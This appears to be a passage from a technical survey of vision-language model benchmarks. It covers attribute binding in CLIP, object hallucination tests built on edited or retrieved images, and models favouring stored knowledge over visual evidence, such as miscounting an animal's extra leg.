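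The papers by Kang and Koishigarina agree that CLIP's scores fail to reflect binding, but they disagree about the remedy. Kang and colleagues write that fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't produce a space with the desired properties. But Koishigarina's matrix re-projects the embeddings, and it raised accuracy on CLEVR to 0.95. Burapacheep and colleagues raised CLIP's group score on ColorSwap from 11.7% to 63.0% by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did fail in Kang and colleagues' own experiments, but those tested spatial relations. Their proof supports only a narrower claim about binding, that an embedding can't represent it by merely adding up separate vectors for objects and attributes.

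### Why contrastive training seldom teaches binding

Contrastive training does little to make a model align the binding information in images and texts. To match a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere with its caption, the model only has to distinguish that caption from the others in the batch. Those hardly ever describe a blue cube and a red sphere, so matching by words alone is nearly always enough. An ImageNet classifier can't learn this shortcut because it has no captions to match.

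Lo puts a limit on how much binding can improve the training loss. Let π be the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and π′ the share that happen to use the same words as the right one. For a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image,

$$\text{improvement from binding} \;\le\; (\pi + \pi')\ln 2 + r$$

where r is tiny if the model easily rejects captions with different words. If one wrong caption in 100,000 used the same words, binding could lower the loss by only about 0.000007 beyond r. CLIP compares each image with thousands of captions at once, so the exact figure doesn't carry over, but swapped captions would still be very rare in its batches.

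With suitable data, the same kind of model can learn to bind attributes to objects. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes and tested them on combinations absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to bind the rest reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. Most of these encoders received lists of symbols instead of pictures, though training on pixels gave similar results. Products of attribute vectors described the successful models' embeddings well, as in the small example above.

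CLIP doesn't seem to have learned such a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its contents. For scenes made of unseen combinations, the predicted image embeddings usually contained the right attributes, but probes identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP may have a partly arbitrary vector for each combination. If so, a linear map trained on some coloured objects may not work as well on others.

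### Generative models

A generative vision-language model gives its language model the image patches along with the question, so it doesn't have to compress the picture into one vector. LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP image encoder, reached a group score of 42.0% on ColorSwap, against its chance level of 6.25%. Its encoder is larger than that of the CLIP model in the same table, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the language model, but the results are consistent with the finding that CLIP's image encoder retains binding information.

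Later generative models make far fewer of these errors. Zhu, Zhang and Tang gave GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, the same tests and used its answer probabilities as similarity scores. Its group score on ColorSwap was 91.1%, and its matching score was 97.4%. Some of the improvement over GPT-4V's 72.0% may come from the scoring method, since GPT-4V had to choose between options in words.

GPT-4.1 still scored below people on Winoground, with a group score of 69.8% compared with 85.5%. Zhu, Zhang and Tang report that GPT-4.1 reaches 91.4% on the matching score, above human performance, but the human figure is a group score, so the comparison favours the model. Some Winoground examples also require abilities other than binding.

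By 2025, the failure on simple colour swaps had nearly disappeared from the best generative models. Newer models probably make even fewer of these errors, since GPT-5.5 scores far higher than GPT-4o on VisualFLIP's edited images. Contrastive models have improved less. When Lo tested 14 of them on SugarCrepe in 2026, captions with swapped words were still the hardest.

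## Adding and removing objects to test for hallucination

A model that binds attributes correctly may still report an object that isn't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. One suspected cause is co-occurrence. If forks and knives usually appear together in the training data, a model that recognises a fork on a table may report a knife too. Co-occurrence differs from misrecognition, in which the model mistakes something visible, such as a spoon handle, for a knife, and from a general tendency to answer "yes", which would make the model report a giraffe on the same table. All three can produce the same wrong answer to "Is there a knife in the image?"

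### What unedited photographs can show

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that co-occurrence contributes to hallucination in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They had four generative models describe photographs from COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object. On average, 42% to 55% of the objects the models hallucinated were among COCO's ten most common kinds. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables. Common objects tend to appear with most other objects, so co-occurrence may explain only the difference of 10 to 16 points.

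Li and colleagues then created POPE, which became the standard test of object hallucination. It uses 500 COCO photographs, each with three yes/no questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three versions, which differ in how they select the absent objects:

- **Random:** any absent objects.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the dataset.
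- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear with the objects in the photograph.

Some early models barely used the picture. LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% of the questions in the random version, although the correct answer to half of them was "no".

POPE also inherited errors from COCO's labels. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked all 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, but in the adversarial version 2.2% were wrong and 7.3% were ambiguous. Annotators are more likely to have missed an object that usually accompanies the others in a photograph, such as a person behind glass. The corrections moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth place among 17 models. Label errors matter most for accurate models, which make few mistakes of their own. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on running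 vision-language agents faster, reports 234 answers that POPE marked as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous cases and 56 were clear errors.

The table shows how often three models reported absent objects after the corrections, calculated from Neuhaus and Hein's counts.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-8B | 2.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
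| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 9.0% | 12.2% | 20.4% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 6.9% | 14.1% | 21.2% |

Co-occurrence would produce the rise from left to right, but some of these errors are misrecognitions. Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from similar or related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. The questions that had these labels now count as questions about absent objects, and they account for at least 51 of InternVL2.5-26B's 111 errors in the random version.

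More fundamentally, unedited photographs can't establish that a neighbouring object caused an error. If a model reports a knife beside a fork, it may be responding to the fork, the plate, the restaurant or all of them together. Photographs without forks don't provide a clean comparison, because they usually show a different place. The tester needs an answer-preserving edit that removes the fork from a photograph that never contained a knife. Let $a_i$ be the model's answer about the knife in photograph i, and $a'_i$ its answer after the fork is gone. Over N photographs,

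$$\text{neighbour effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(\mathbf{1}[a_i = \text{yes}] - \mathbf{1}[a'_i = \text{yes}]\Big)$$

If a model reports a knife in 30 of 100 such photographs before the edit and in 10 after it, the effect is 20 percentage points, and the remaining 10 errors need another explanation.

### Removing objects

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, edited POPE's photographs. One program outlined every object of a chosen kind, and the inpainting program LaMa erased the objects and filled the gaps. People then discarded or repaired pictures with leftover traces, such as a shadow or a cat's tail. This produced 1,727 edited pictures. There are 26,118 questions about these and the 500 originals.

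Suppose the original shows an apple and the edited picture doesn't. The question "Is there an apple?" has four possible pairs of answers:

| Before removal | After removal | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True understanding |
| No | Yes | Ignorance |
| Yes | Yes | Stubbornness, positive |
| No | No | Stubbornness, negative |

Each score is the percentage of questions about removed objects with that outcome, so the four add up to 100. A fifth score, indecision, covers questions about all other objects. It is the percentage for which the model was right about one picture and wrong about the other:

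$$\text{indecision} = 100\cdot\frac{\#\{\text{right, then wrong}\} + \#\{\text{wrong, then right}\}}{\#\{\text{questions about other objects}\}}$$

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | True understanding | "Yes" both times | Indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 74.9% | 24.3% | 72.0% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 79.7% | 32.6% | 61.3% | 5.6% |
| InstructBLIP, 7B | 82.0% | 33.5% | 51.3% | 5.2% |
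| mPLUG-Owl2, 7B | 69.1% | 24.6% | 72.1% | 7.0% |
| Shikra, 7B | 84.5% | 52.7% | 31.2% | 5.7% |

Most failures were repeated "yes" answers, and a general tendency to answer "yes" explains only some of them. Moon and colleagues' figures imply that the larger LLaVA answered "yes" to about 34% of all questions about absent objects, but to 72% of those about objects the edit had removed. For Shikra, the figures were about 12% and 32%. Unlike most absent objects, a removed object belonged in the scene, so the surroundings probably suggest it strongly. Faint traces of the erased object could have the same effect, although the manual repairs make this less likely.

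These scores don't measure how a neighbouring object affects the answer, because the edit removes the object in the question. The indecision score includes the relevant cases. If a model wrongly reports an orange beside an apple and stops when the apple is removed, the apple probably caused the error. But the score also counts every other changed answer, including those about objects that are present. Individual scenes are more informative. In one, removing a vase or a book corrected most of Shikra's wrong answers, and in another, removing a couch made Shikra miss a book that was still there. The overall rates of 5% to 7% are low, and some of these changes may be side effects of the editing.

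*Causal-HalBench* (2025), which uses inpainting to test for co-occurrence bias, also reports small average changes. LLaVA-NeXT-8B's accuracy on contextual objects fell from 90.9% to 86.4% after the edit, while its accuracy on absent objects rose from 81.1% to 82.2%.

### Inserting objects

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoHallusion*, looked for edits most likely to mislead a particular model. They first questioned the model in words to learn which objects it associates with a scene, then edited the picture in one of three ways:

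- They pasted in an object that doesn't belong, such as a cooking pot in an office, and tested whether the model missed it.
- They pasted in one object of a familiar pair, such as a coffee maker, and asked about the other, such as coffee beans.
- They erased an object that the model strongly associates with the scene and asked whether it was there.

Wu and colleagues report success rates of 97.7% on generated scenes and 98.7% on photographs. They asked several questions about each picture, including some about positions, and counted a success if any answer was wrong or two answers conflicted, so these rates can be much higher than the error rate on single questions. For example, a model that errs independently on 30% of questions would fail on 97% of pictures if asked ten questions about each. On the benchmark they assembled from these pictures, GPT-4V-Turbo answered 66.0% of individual questions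 correctly and Claude 3 answered 37.1%.

The second kind of edit is close to the test needed for co-occurrence. However, the success rates count all errors after the coffee maker appears, including those the model would have made without it.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that context matters. Wu and colleagues pasted objects of the same size into scenes in the same way and tested GPT-4V-Turbo on the pictures. The model gave at least one wrong answer about what was present in 62.0% of pictures when the object was out of place, 50.5% when it was random and 27.5% when it suited the scene. Visible marks of pasting can't easily explain the difference, because all three sets have them. Visibility also matters, since doubling the width and height of the out-of-place objects reduced the rate from 62.0% to 43.5%. Most of the errors were failures to report an object, which shows that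 context can suppress a correct answer as well as prompt a false one.

### Ranking photographs by a suspected cue

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, compared unedited photographs on a larger scale. For each target object, such as a fire hydrant, the method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear with the target, such as a road. Filters remove parts of the target and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.
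2. An object detector, OWLv2, looks for each cue in every photograph. A photograph's score for a cue is the detector's highest confidence in any match, or zero if there is none.
3. For each cue, the method takes the K photographs with the highest scores and the K with the lowest. K is 100 for COCO and 50 for ImageNet.
4. The model says whether it sees the target in each photograph, in response to three differently worded questions.

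When none of the photographs contains the target, every "yes" is a hallucination. If $\text{HR}_s$ is the rate of "yes" answers on the K photographs with the highest scores and $\text{HR}_c$ the rate on the K with the lowest, the hallucination gap is

$$\text{HR gap} = \text{HR}_s - \text{HR}_c$$

The researchers keep the cue with the largest gap for each target, then average over all the targets.

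| Model | COCO: cue present | COCO: cue absent | ImageNet: cue present | ImageNet: cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 13.5% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 6.8% | 0.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 18.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

On COCO, models hallucinated at least about 5 times as often with the cue as without it. On ImageNet, the ratio was at least 18 for four models and about 10 for Qwen3.5, the newest. These ratios depend heavily on the very low hallucination rates without the cue, so the differences of 5 to 19 percentage points are a better measure of its effect. The cues also helped models recognise targets that were present. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of targets with the cue and 67.6% without it.

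Ranking photographs doesn't isolate the cue's effect. A photograph with a road usually shows a street, with cars, pavements and perhaps a red post that resembles a hydrant, while a photograph without a road may show a kitchen. The gap between the two groups measures the combined effect of these differences. On ImageNet, the contrast is especially wide because the photographs are a random sample from other classes. Some photographs may also contain the target without a label for it, which is more likely when the cue is present. Hosseini and colleagues left out three COCO classes for this reason, including keyboards.

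Keeping only the largest gap for each target also inflates the average. If a model hallucinated in 2% of photographs regardless of the cue, the largest of 20 independent gaps on ImageNet would typically be about 5 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues report that their gaps exceed those of a random baseline, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result.

They also intervened more directly, taking photographs that contained the target and withholding the patches that showed it from the image encoder. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the target in 35.3% of photographs with the cue and 15.1% of those without it. It did so for only 5.5% of black images, so the rest of the picture prompted most of these answers. But the missing patches can leave an outline of the target, which may reveal what was removed.

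### Searching the web for misleading photographs

POPE covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched billions of web images for hallucinations of 380 kinds of object. It started with text descriptions of misleading scenes, or with generated images optimised to make the model answer "yes" while an object detector did not find the object. It then used CLIP to retrieve similar real photographs and kept those that misled the model in the same way. To rule out isolated errors, it checked whether further similar photographs had the same effect.

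For three generative models, the search found more than 950,000 images in 19,000 clusters. Some clusters are consistent with co-occurrence, such as mountainsides where a model reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, or sheet music where it reported a cello. Others are harder to explain, such as pictures of beads where PaliGemma reported a leopard, perhaps because "leopard beads" exist. People checked a sample of PaliGemma's images and found that 5.2% actually contained the reported object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

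The researchers used the images that misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 to build a harder test, DASH-B. LLaVA-OneVision, which wasn't used to select the images, correctly denied 95.8% of absent objects on POPE but only 60.1% on DASH-B. A high POPE score therefore doesn't mean that a model no longer hallucinates objects. But because the search selects for failures, DASH-B doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use, and because the images aren't edited, it can't show which part of a picture causes them.

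### Where the associations come from

Li and colleagues suspected that early generative models hallucinated objects because of their fine-tuning data, which came mostly from COCO. But Qu and Xie's tests with unusual companion objects showed that CLIP has similar associations before it is connected to a language model. To test whether these associations carry over to a generative model, Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA on a CLIP encoder whose pretraining captions they could inspect. They then averaged the PMI of the word pairs in each question and its correct answer.

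On open-ended questions about photographs, this LLaVA was 15 points more accurate for the 5% of examples with the most usual word pairs than for the 5% with the least usual. The gap was 13 points with OpenAI's own encoder. Enlarging the encoder barely helped. These comparisons use unedited photographs, and questions about unusual combinations may be harder for other reasons. Qu and Xie also found that this LLaVA tends to say "yes" about things that commonly occur together, but they measured this only on questions whose correct answer was "yes", so it doesn't directly show that usual pairings increase hallucination.

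The encoder and the language model both affect how often a vision-language model hallucinates. Augustin and colleagues compared two generative models that differed only in their encoders. The one with CLIP hallucinated on 60% of the misleading images, and the one with SigLIP on 43%. With the encoder fixed, changing the language model in LLaVA-NeXT from Vicuna to Llama reduced the rate from 49% to 26% on one set of images. In both comparisons, the model that hallucinated less also recognised about 6% fewer of the objects that were present, so part of the reduction came from answering "yes" less often in general.

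### Newer models

In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested more recent generative models on pictures with an object erased. They chose pairs of objects that often appear together in Visual Genome, a large set of photographs with labelled relationships, and had an image editor remove one object from each pair. One picture shows a skateboard without wheels. People checked the 1,595 edited pictures and their 19,140 questions.

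| Model | Accuracy, answering directly | Accuracy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 64.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 55.6% | 47.2% |
| InternVL3, 8B | 51.6% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 29.3% | 43.8% |

The wording of the questions lowers these scores. Some questions offer a false choice, such as whether the skateboard has wheels or chicken wings, when the right answer is "neither". Models averaged 31.6% on such questions and 57.8% on direct ones. A model may pick "wheels" because the question seems to require one of the two, even if it can tell that both are missing.

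Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to sort the errors that followed written reasoning. It classified 34.8% as associations between scenes and objects, 33.2% as activities that suggest a participant, and 26.9% as whole objects that suggest a missing part. These categories assume that co-occurrence caused the errors, so the percentages can't confirm that it did. The scores also come only from edited pictures. Asking these newer models about the same absent objects before and after removing a neighbouring object would show how much of their remaining error is due to co-occurrence.

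## When the image contradicts what the model knows

A generative vision-language model that recognises a dog can use stored knowledge to answer how many legs it has, without counting them. The answer "four" is right for nearly every photograph of a dog, but wrong for an edited one with five visible legs. ImageNet classifiers can't take this shortcut because they only name the object.

The wrong answer here comes from what the model has learned about the object itself, rather than from surrounding objects as in co-occurrence errors. Weak counting is harder to rule out as a cause, because a model that undercounts a five-legged dog's legs by one also answers "four".

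### VLMBias

In 2025, Vo and colleagues found an average accuracy of 17.05% and bias rate of 75.70% on their benchmark VLMBias, which covers seven domains. Its questions are neutral. For example, "How many legs does this animal have?" mentions neither the species nor the usual number of legs. The table gives averages for the five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini).

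| Domain | Edit | Accuracy | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | Changed stripes, circles or curves | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
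| Optical illusions | Lines or circles altered to reverse the answer | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |

All five models identified the subjects and gave the right counts on 66 unaltered images. This confirms that they could recognize the subjects, but not that they could count, because recalling the usual numbers would also score 100%. This matters for game boards, where a model that answers 19 for a Go board with an added 20th line may be unable to count 20 lines in any picture.

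The overall average also combines different kinds of tests. Half of the illusion pictures are the original illusions, for which the well-known answer is correct. Without the illusion domain, average accuracy falls to 11.4%. The patterned grids don't test stored knowledge, since the researchers invented the patterns. Errors on the grids usually matched the surrounding cells, so a model can also follow a pattern within the picture.

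Removing the backgrounds raised average accuracy by 21 points, to 38.14%, and lowered the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the usual answer. But for drawn images, they sometimes changed the design so much that it no longer resembled the familiar subject, so the gain may come from making the subject harder to recognise. The bias rate fell by about twice as much as accuracy rose, so many of the usual answers were replaced by other wrong answers, which suggests that weak counting was part of the problem.

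### CounterCount

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that reduces the role of weak counting. The researchers used an image generator to make 554 pairs of realistic pictures, mostly with small counts, and checked every pair by hand. One picture in each pair is ordinary, and the other has an unusual number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The pictures cover 379 subjects in 17 categories. The main test offers four possible answers, including the correct count and the usual count.

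The evaluation covered 16 generative models with reasoning switched off: 14 open models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these figures are majority votes of 25 screened annotators, and a single person would probably score lower.

The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors matched the usual count. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced a match a third of the time. When the models had to write the number themselves, about 74% of errors still matched the usual count, so the list of options doesn't explain the pattern.

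High accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict high accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but reached only 47.5% on altered ones, below two open models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). Sonnet 5 might do better in everyday use, where reasoning is often on.

Results also depended on the subject and the edit. Accuracy was 20% for bugs and 82% for houses and other buildings. Models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed and 22–36% of pictures with parts added. Accuracy fell from 69% for pictures with two of the counted part to 20% for those with seven or more, so weak counting also contributes to the errors.

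Alzahrani and colleagues then tried four ways of reducing the errors on altered pictures:

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Let the model reason first | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

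Blurring makes the subject harder to recognise but leaves the parts countable. The 4-point improvement is evidence that models give some of the usual answers because they recognise the subject. The full effect of recognition may be larger, because the shape of a sharp leg or feather can still reveal the animal. When warned that counts might be unrealistic and told to count only what they saw, models still averaged only 53.8% accuracy.

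### PriVE-Bench

Models also rely on stored knowledge for questions that don't involve counting. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, which has 1,469 altered images in five domains. Some show objects with missing parts, altered fashion logos, or common objects with unusual properties, such as the wrong colour. In the medical domain, the researchers replaced the tumour in a brain scan with the same tumour from another type of scan, so its brightness no longer fits the surrounding tissue.

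The table gives averages over eight generative models, followed by GPT-5's accuracy on original and altered images.

| Domain | Original | Altered | Usual answer on altered images | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object parts | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% | 97.1% → 57.7% |
| Counting | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% | 93.2% → 15.1% |
| Fashion logos | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 67.8% → 44.3% |
| Common objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% | 72.6% → 85.1% |
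| Brain scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% | 60.8% → 31.5% |

Counting had the largest drop. GPT-5 gave the usual answer for 84.5% of the altered counting pictures. But the prompts included the usual fact before the question, and reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, so a model may have repeated the prompt instead of recalling the fact. These scores probably overstate how often the error occurs with neutral questions. The medical results are weak evidence of reliance on stored knowledge, because the models also did badly on the original scans.

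Sun and colleagues also tested whether a closer view would help by giving models either a crop of the relevant region or the full picture with an enlarged panel beside it. The two closed models improved with both. GPT-5 gained 4.5 points with crops, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 with enlarged panels. The six open models lost about 3 points on average. The researchers had already located the relevant region, so a model that has to find it itself may gain less.

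Neither closer view improved average accuracy on counting. Showing the original and altered pictures together raised it by 12.1 points but lowered accuracy on missing object parts by 17.4 points. The closer views may have helped less than removing the background did in VLMBias because the prompt still stated the usual fact.

### Newer models

The early VLMBias scores are out of date. GPT-5 reached 30.72% later in 2025, mainly because it got 84.72% of the chess-piece questions right. It got only 4.76% of the animal-leg questions right. By August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached 60.3%, according to *SABRE* (2026). That figure may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones, because it appears to include yes/no questions. VLMBias had also been public for more than a year, so its images could have entered training data. The same model scored only 22.3% on SABRE-Prior, a new set of 600 automatically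 generated images.

Recent models look better in a test that uses diagrams. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) uses UML class diagrams, which programmers draw to show how parts of a program relate. An arrow from "Dog" to "Animal" means that a dog is a kind of animal. The researchers reversed the arrow, so the diagram contradicted common knowledge but kept the same words and layout. This edit avoids the side effects of using an image generator.

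Eight open models lost an average of 33.5 points when the arrow was reversed. GPT-5.4 did about as well on the reversed diagrams (91.1%) as on the usual ones (90.7%). On diagrams with three classes and every arrow reversed, it scored 86.1%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 65.4%. Reading one arrow is easier than counting an animal's legs, so these results don't conflict with CounterCount's lower scores.

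These tests show that the error was still common in mid-2026 models that answered without reasoning. None of the tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how common the error is in those models.

### Model size, names and reasoning

The studies differ on whether larger models are more biased. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models were more biased. Qwen2.5-VL's bias rate rose from 52.56% with 7 billion parameters to 67.94% with 72 billion, and Pixtral's rose similarly. In CounterCount, larger models were generally more accurate and less biased, with Gemma 3 as the exception.

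A low bias rate can mean that a small model makes more varied mistakes. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL was only 3 points more accurate than the larger one. Cheng and colleagues checked for this by replacing the class names with initials, such as "D" and "A", so that no usual answer existed. Even then, the InternVL3.5 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters could not reliably read the arrows, so their low scores on reversed diagrams are weak evidence of bias. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on simple reversed diagrams rose from 21.7% for the smallest model to 80.3% for the largest, but the largest scored only 32.2% on the three-class diagrams.

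Larger models therefore seem to read pictures better, which usually helps, but this improvement doesn't always carry over to harder pictures. Training can matter more than size. Moondream, with 2 billion parameters, can mark the position of each object it counts. It scored 74.36% on the altered animals in VLMBias, where the five much larger models averaged 2.12%. Molmo 72B can also mark positions, and scored 90.11% on the animal questions where it did so.

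Researchers also disagree about whether naming the subject makes errors more likely. When Vo and colleagues added names such as "Nike" or "Sudoku" to the questions, the average accuracy of two models fell by 4.75 points. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names with general ones, such as "parrot" with "animal", and found almost no change across 16 models.

These findings are compatible if the name matters only when it gives the model information that the image doesn't. A model can recognise a realistic parrot without being told what it is. In VLMBias, chess pieces accounted for over half of the average drop in accuracy. Accuracy on animals didn't change, but it was already too low to fall much. In Cheng and colleagues' diagrams, only the names suggest a usual answer.

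Reasoning helps some models, but less than one might expect. The three reasoning models in the original VLMBias study averaged 18.3% accuracy, compared with 15.2% for the other two. They did much better than the others on chess pieces and about as badly on animal legs. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell. The drop doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, because models may reason longer about harder questions.

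The model o3 answered 36.1% of questions without any reasoning. When given tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, o4-mini used them on only 29.66% of questions. Its accuracy was 51.59% when it used the tools and 25.08% overall, but it may have used them on questions where they were more likely to help.

In CounterCount, reasoning raised accuracy by only 3.8 points in a single run with four open models. In ReactBench, most models became less accurate at looking for erased objects after reasoning. Reasoning can lead a model to check each of a dog's legs, but it can also lead it to restate that dogs have four. It's unclear how much GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5 would gain, since Alzahrani and colleagues didn't test them with reasoning on.

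### Whether models detect the evidence but don't use it

Vo et al. and Alzahrani et al. both argue that models contain the visual information they need but that stored knowledge overrides it. If so, developers may need to change how the language model uses the image rather than build a better image encoder.

Vo and colleagues tested this on a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, using linear probes that distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals. The table compares the probes with the model's own answers and includes a control with four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number.

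| | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the image encoder | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connector | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |
| Guessing | 50.00% | 50.00% |

The model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, even though a probe on its last layer could separate the two groups. But the model also did poorly on the rectangles, where no stored fact could interfere, so much of its difficulty must come from turning visual information into a number. Its language model has only 0.5 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

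The animal probes may also have learned to detect traces of image editing instead of legs. An image generator made the four-legged pictures, then edited them to add a fifth leg, and the probes were trained on thousands of these pictures. The rectangles avoid this problem, but they don't test whether the encoder detects an extra leg on a dog.

Alzahrani and colleagues examined the language model's attention weights. In two models, the counted parts received 35.2% and 19.6% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. That could be because clearly visible parts attract more attention and are easier to count. The researchers therefore changed the weights directly. If $w_j$ is an attention head's weight on part j of the input, its new weight is

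$$\tilde{w}_j = \frac{\alpha_j w_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k w_k}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is 2 or 3 for image patches that show the counted parts. For other patches it is 1, which leaves them in place, or 0, which removes them. If a giraffe's heads received 10% of the attention, a factor of 3 with nothing removed would raise this to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25%.

Changing 5% to 10% of the heads in this way raised average accuracy by 3.3 points. Because the method adds no information, some of the evidence must already have been available to the model. But the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best, which inflates the gain. About half of the answers were also still wrong. The experiments therefore show that some errors occur because models fail to use available evidence, but they don't establish that most do.

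### Whether trusting the usual answer is sensible

Five-legged dogs are so rare that a model might be right to distrust its own count. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs. A model detects five legs in 90% of those pictures, but also, by mistake, in 1% of pictures of ordinary dogs. When it detects five legs, the probability that the dog really has five is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

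The model should answer "four". A model that does this would score very badly on a test made of altered pictures, but on ordinary photographs it would make fewer errors than one that always reported the number it counted. The argument is especially strong for missing parts, because a leg that isn't visible in a photograph is usually hidden behind something. That may be one reason models gave the usual count more often when parts were removed.

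The usual answer should matter less as the visual evidence gets clearer. Vo and colleagues showed people pictures of animals with an extra leg. After a fifth of a second, people gave the correct count 50% of the time and the usual count 34% of the time. After two seconds, they gave the correct count 94% of the time and the usual count 5% of the time. The pictures therefore contained enough evidence to justify abandoning the usual answer, at least for an observer who can count well, and the models had no such time limit.

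The argument also depends on anomalies being rare. If half of the pictures are altered, the same calculation gives a 98.9% probability that a dog with five detected legs really has five. A model warned that some pictures are altered should therefore rely much more on what it detects. In CounterCount, the warning raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, so the models either didn't adjust enough or couldn't count the parts reliably.

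A stronger hint separates these explanations for o4-mini. Vo and colleagues told it that the animal had an unusual number of legs and gave it labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal. The share of its answers giving the usual count fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, so most of its new answers were also wrong. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but it may have copied the five-legged example, since always answering "five" would have scored about 75%.

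Even a model that weighs the probabilities correctly can be useless for finding exceptions. If one car in 10,000 leaves a factory with a wheel nut missing, a model that always reports the usual number of nuts is right 99.99% of the time and never finds a faulty car.

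## Text-only baselines, prompt wording and other confounds

A model can answer correctly about most ordinary photographs from stored knowledge, so a high score on them may come from recall rather than vision. Testers check for this with a text-only baseline, which is the model's score on a visual benchmark without the images. A high baseline means that many answers can be guessed from the questions or captions alone. Prompt wording and the other contents of a photograph can also distort a score.

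### Captions that reveal the answer

The altered captions in caption-choice tests such as ARO are called hard negatives. Programs that make them by replacing or moving words often produce odd sentences, such as "olives and grapes inside a plate", which a language model can reject without the photograph.

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two text-only models on 10 existing tasks. One model rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other rates its grammar. On 9 of the tasks, the better of the two beat all 17 CLIP models in the study.

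| Task | Guessing | Better text-only model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, swapped attributes | 50% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 20% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 16.7% | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50% | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50% | 82.5% | 87.9% |
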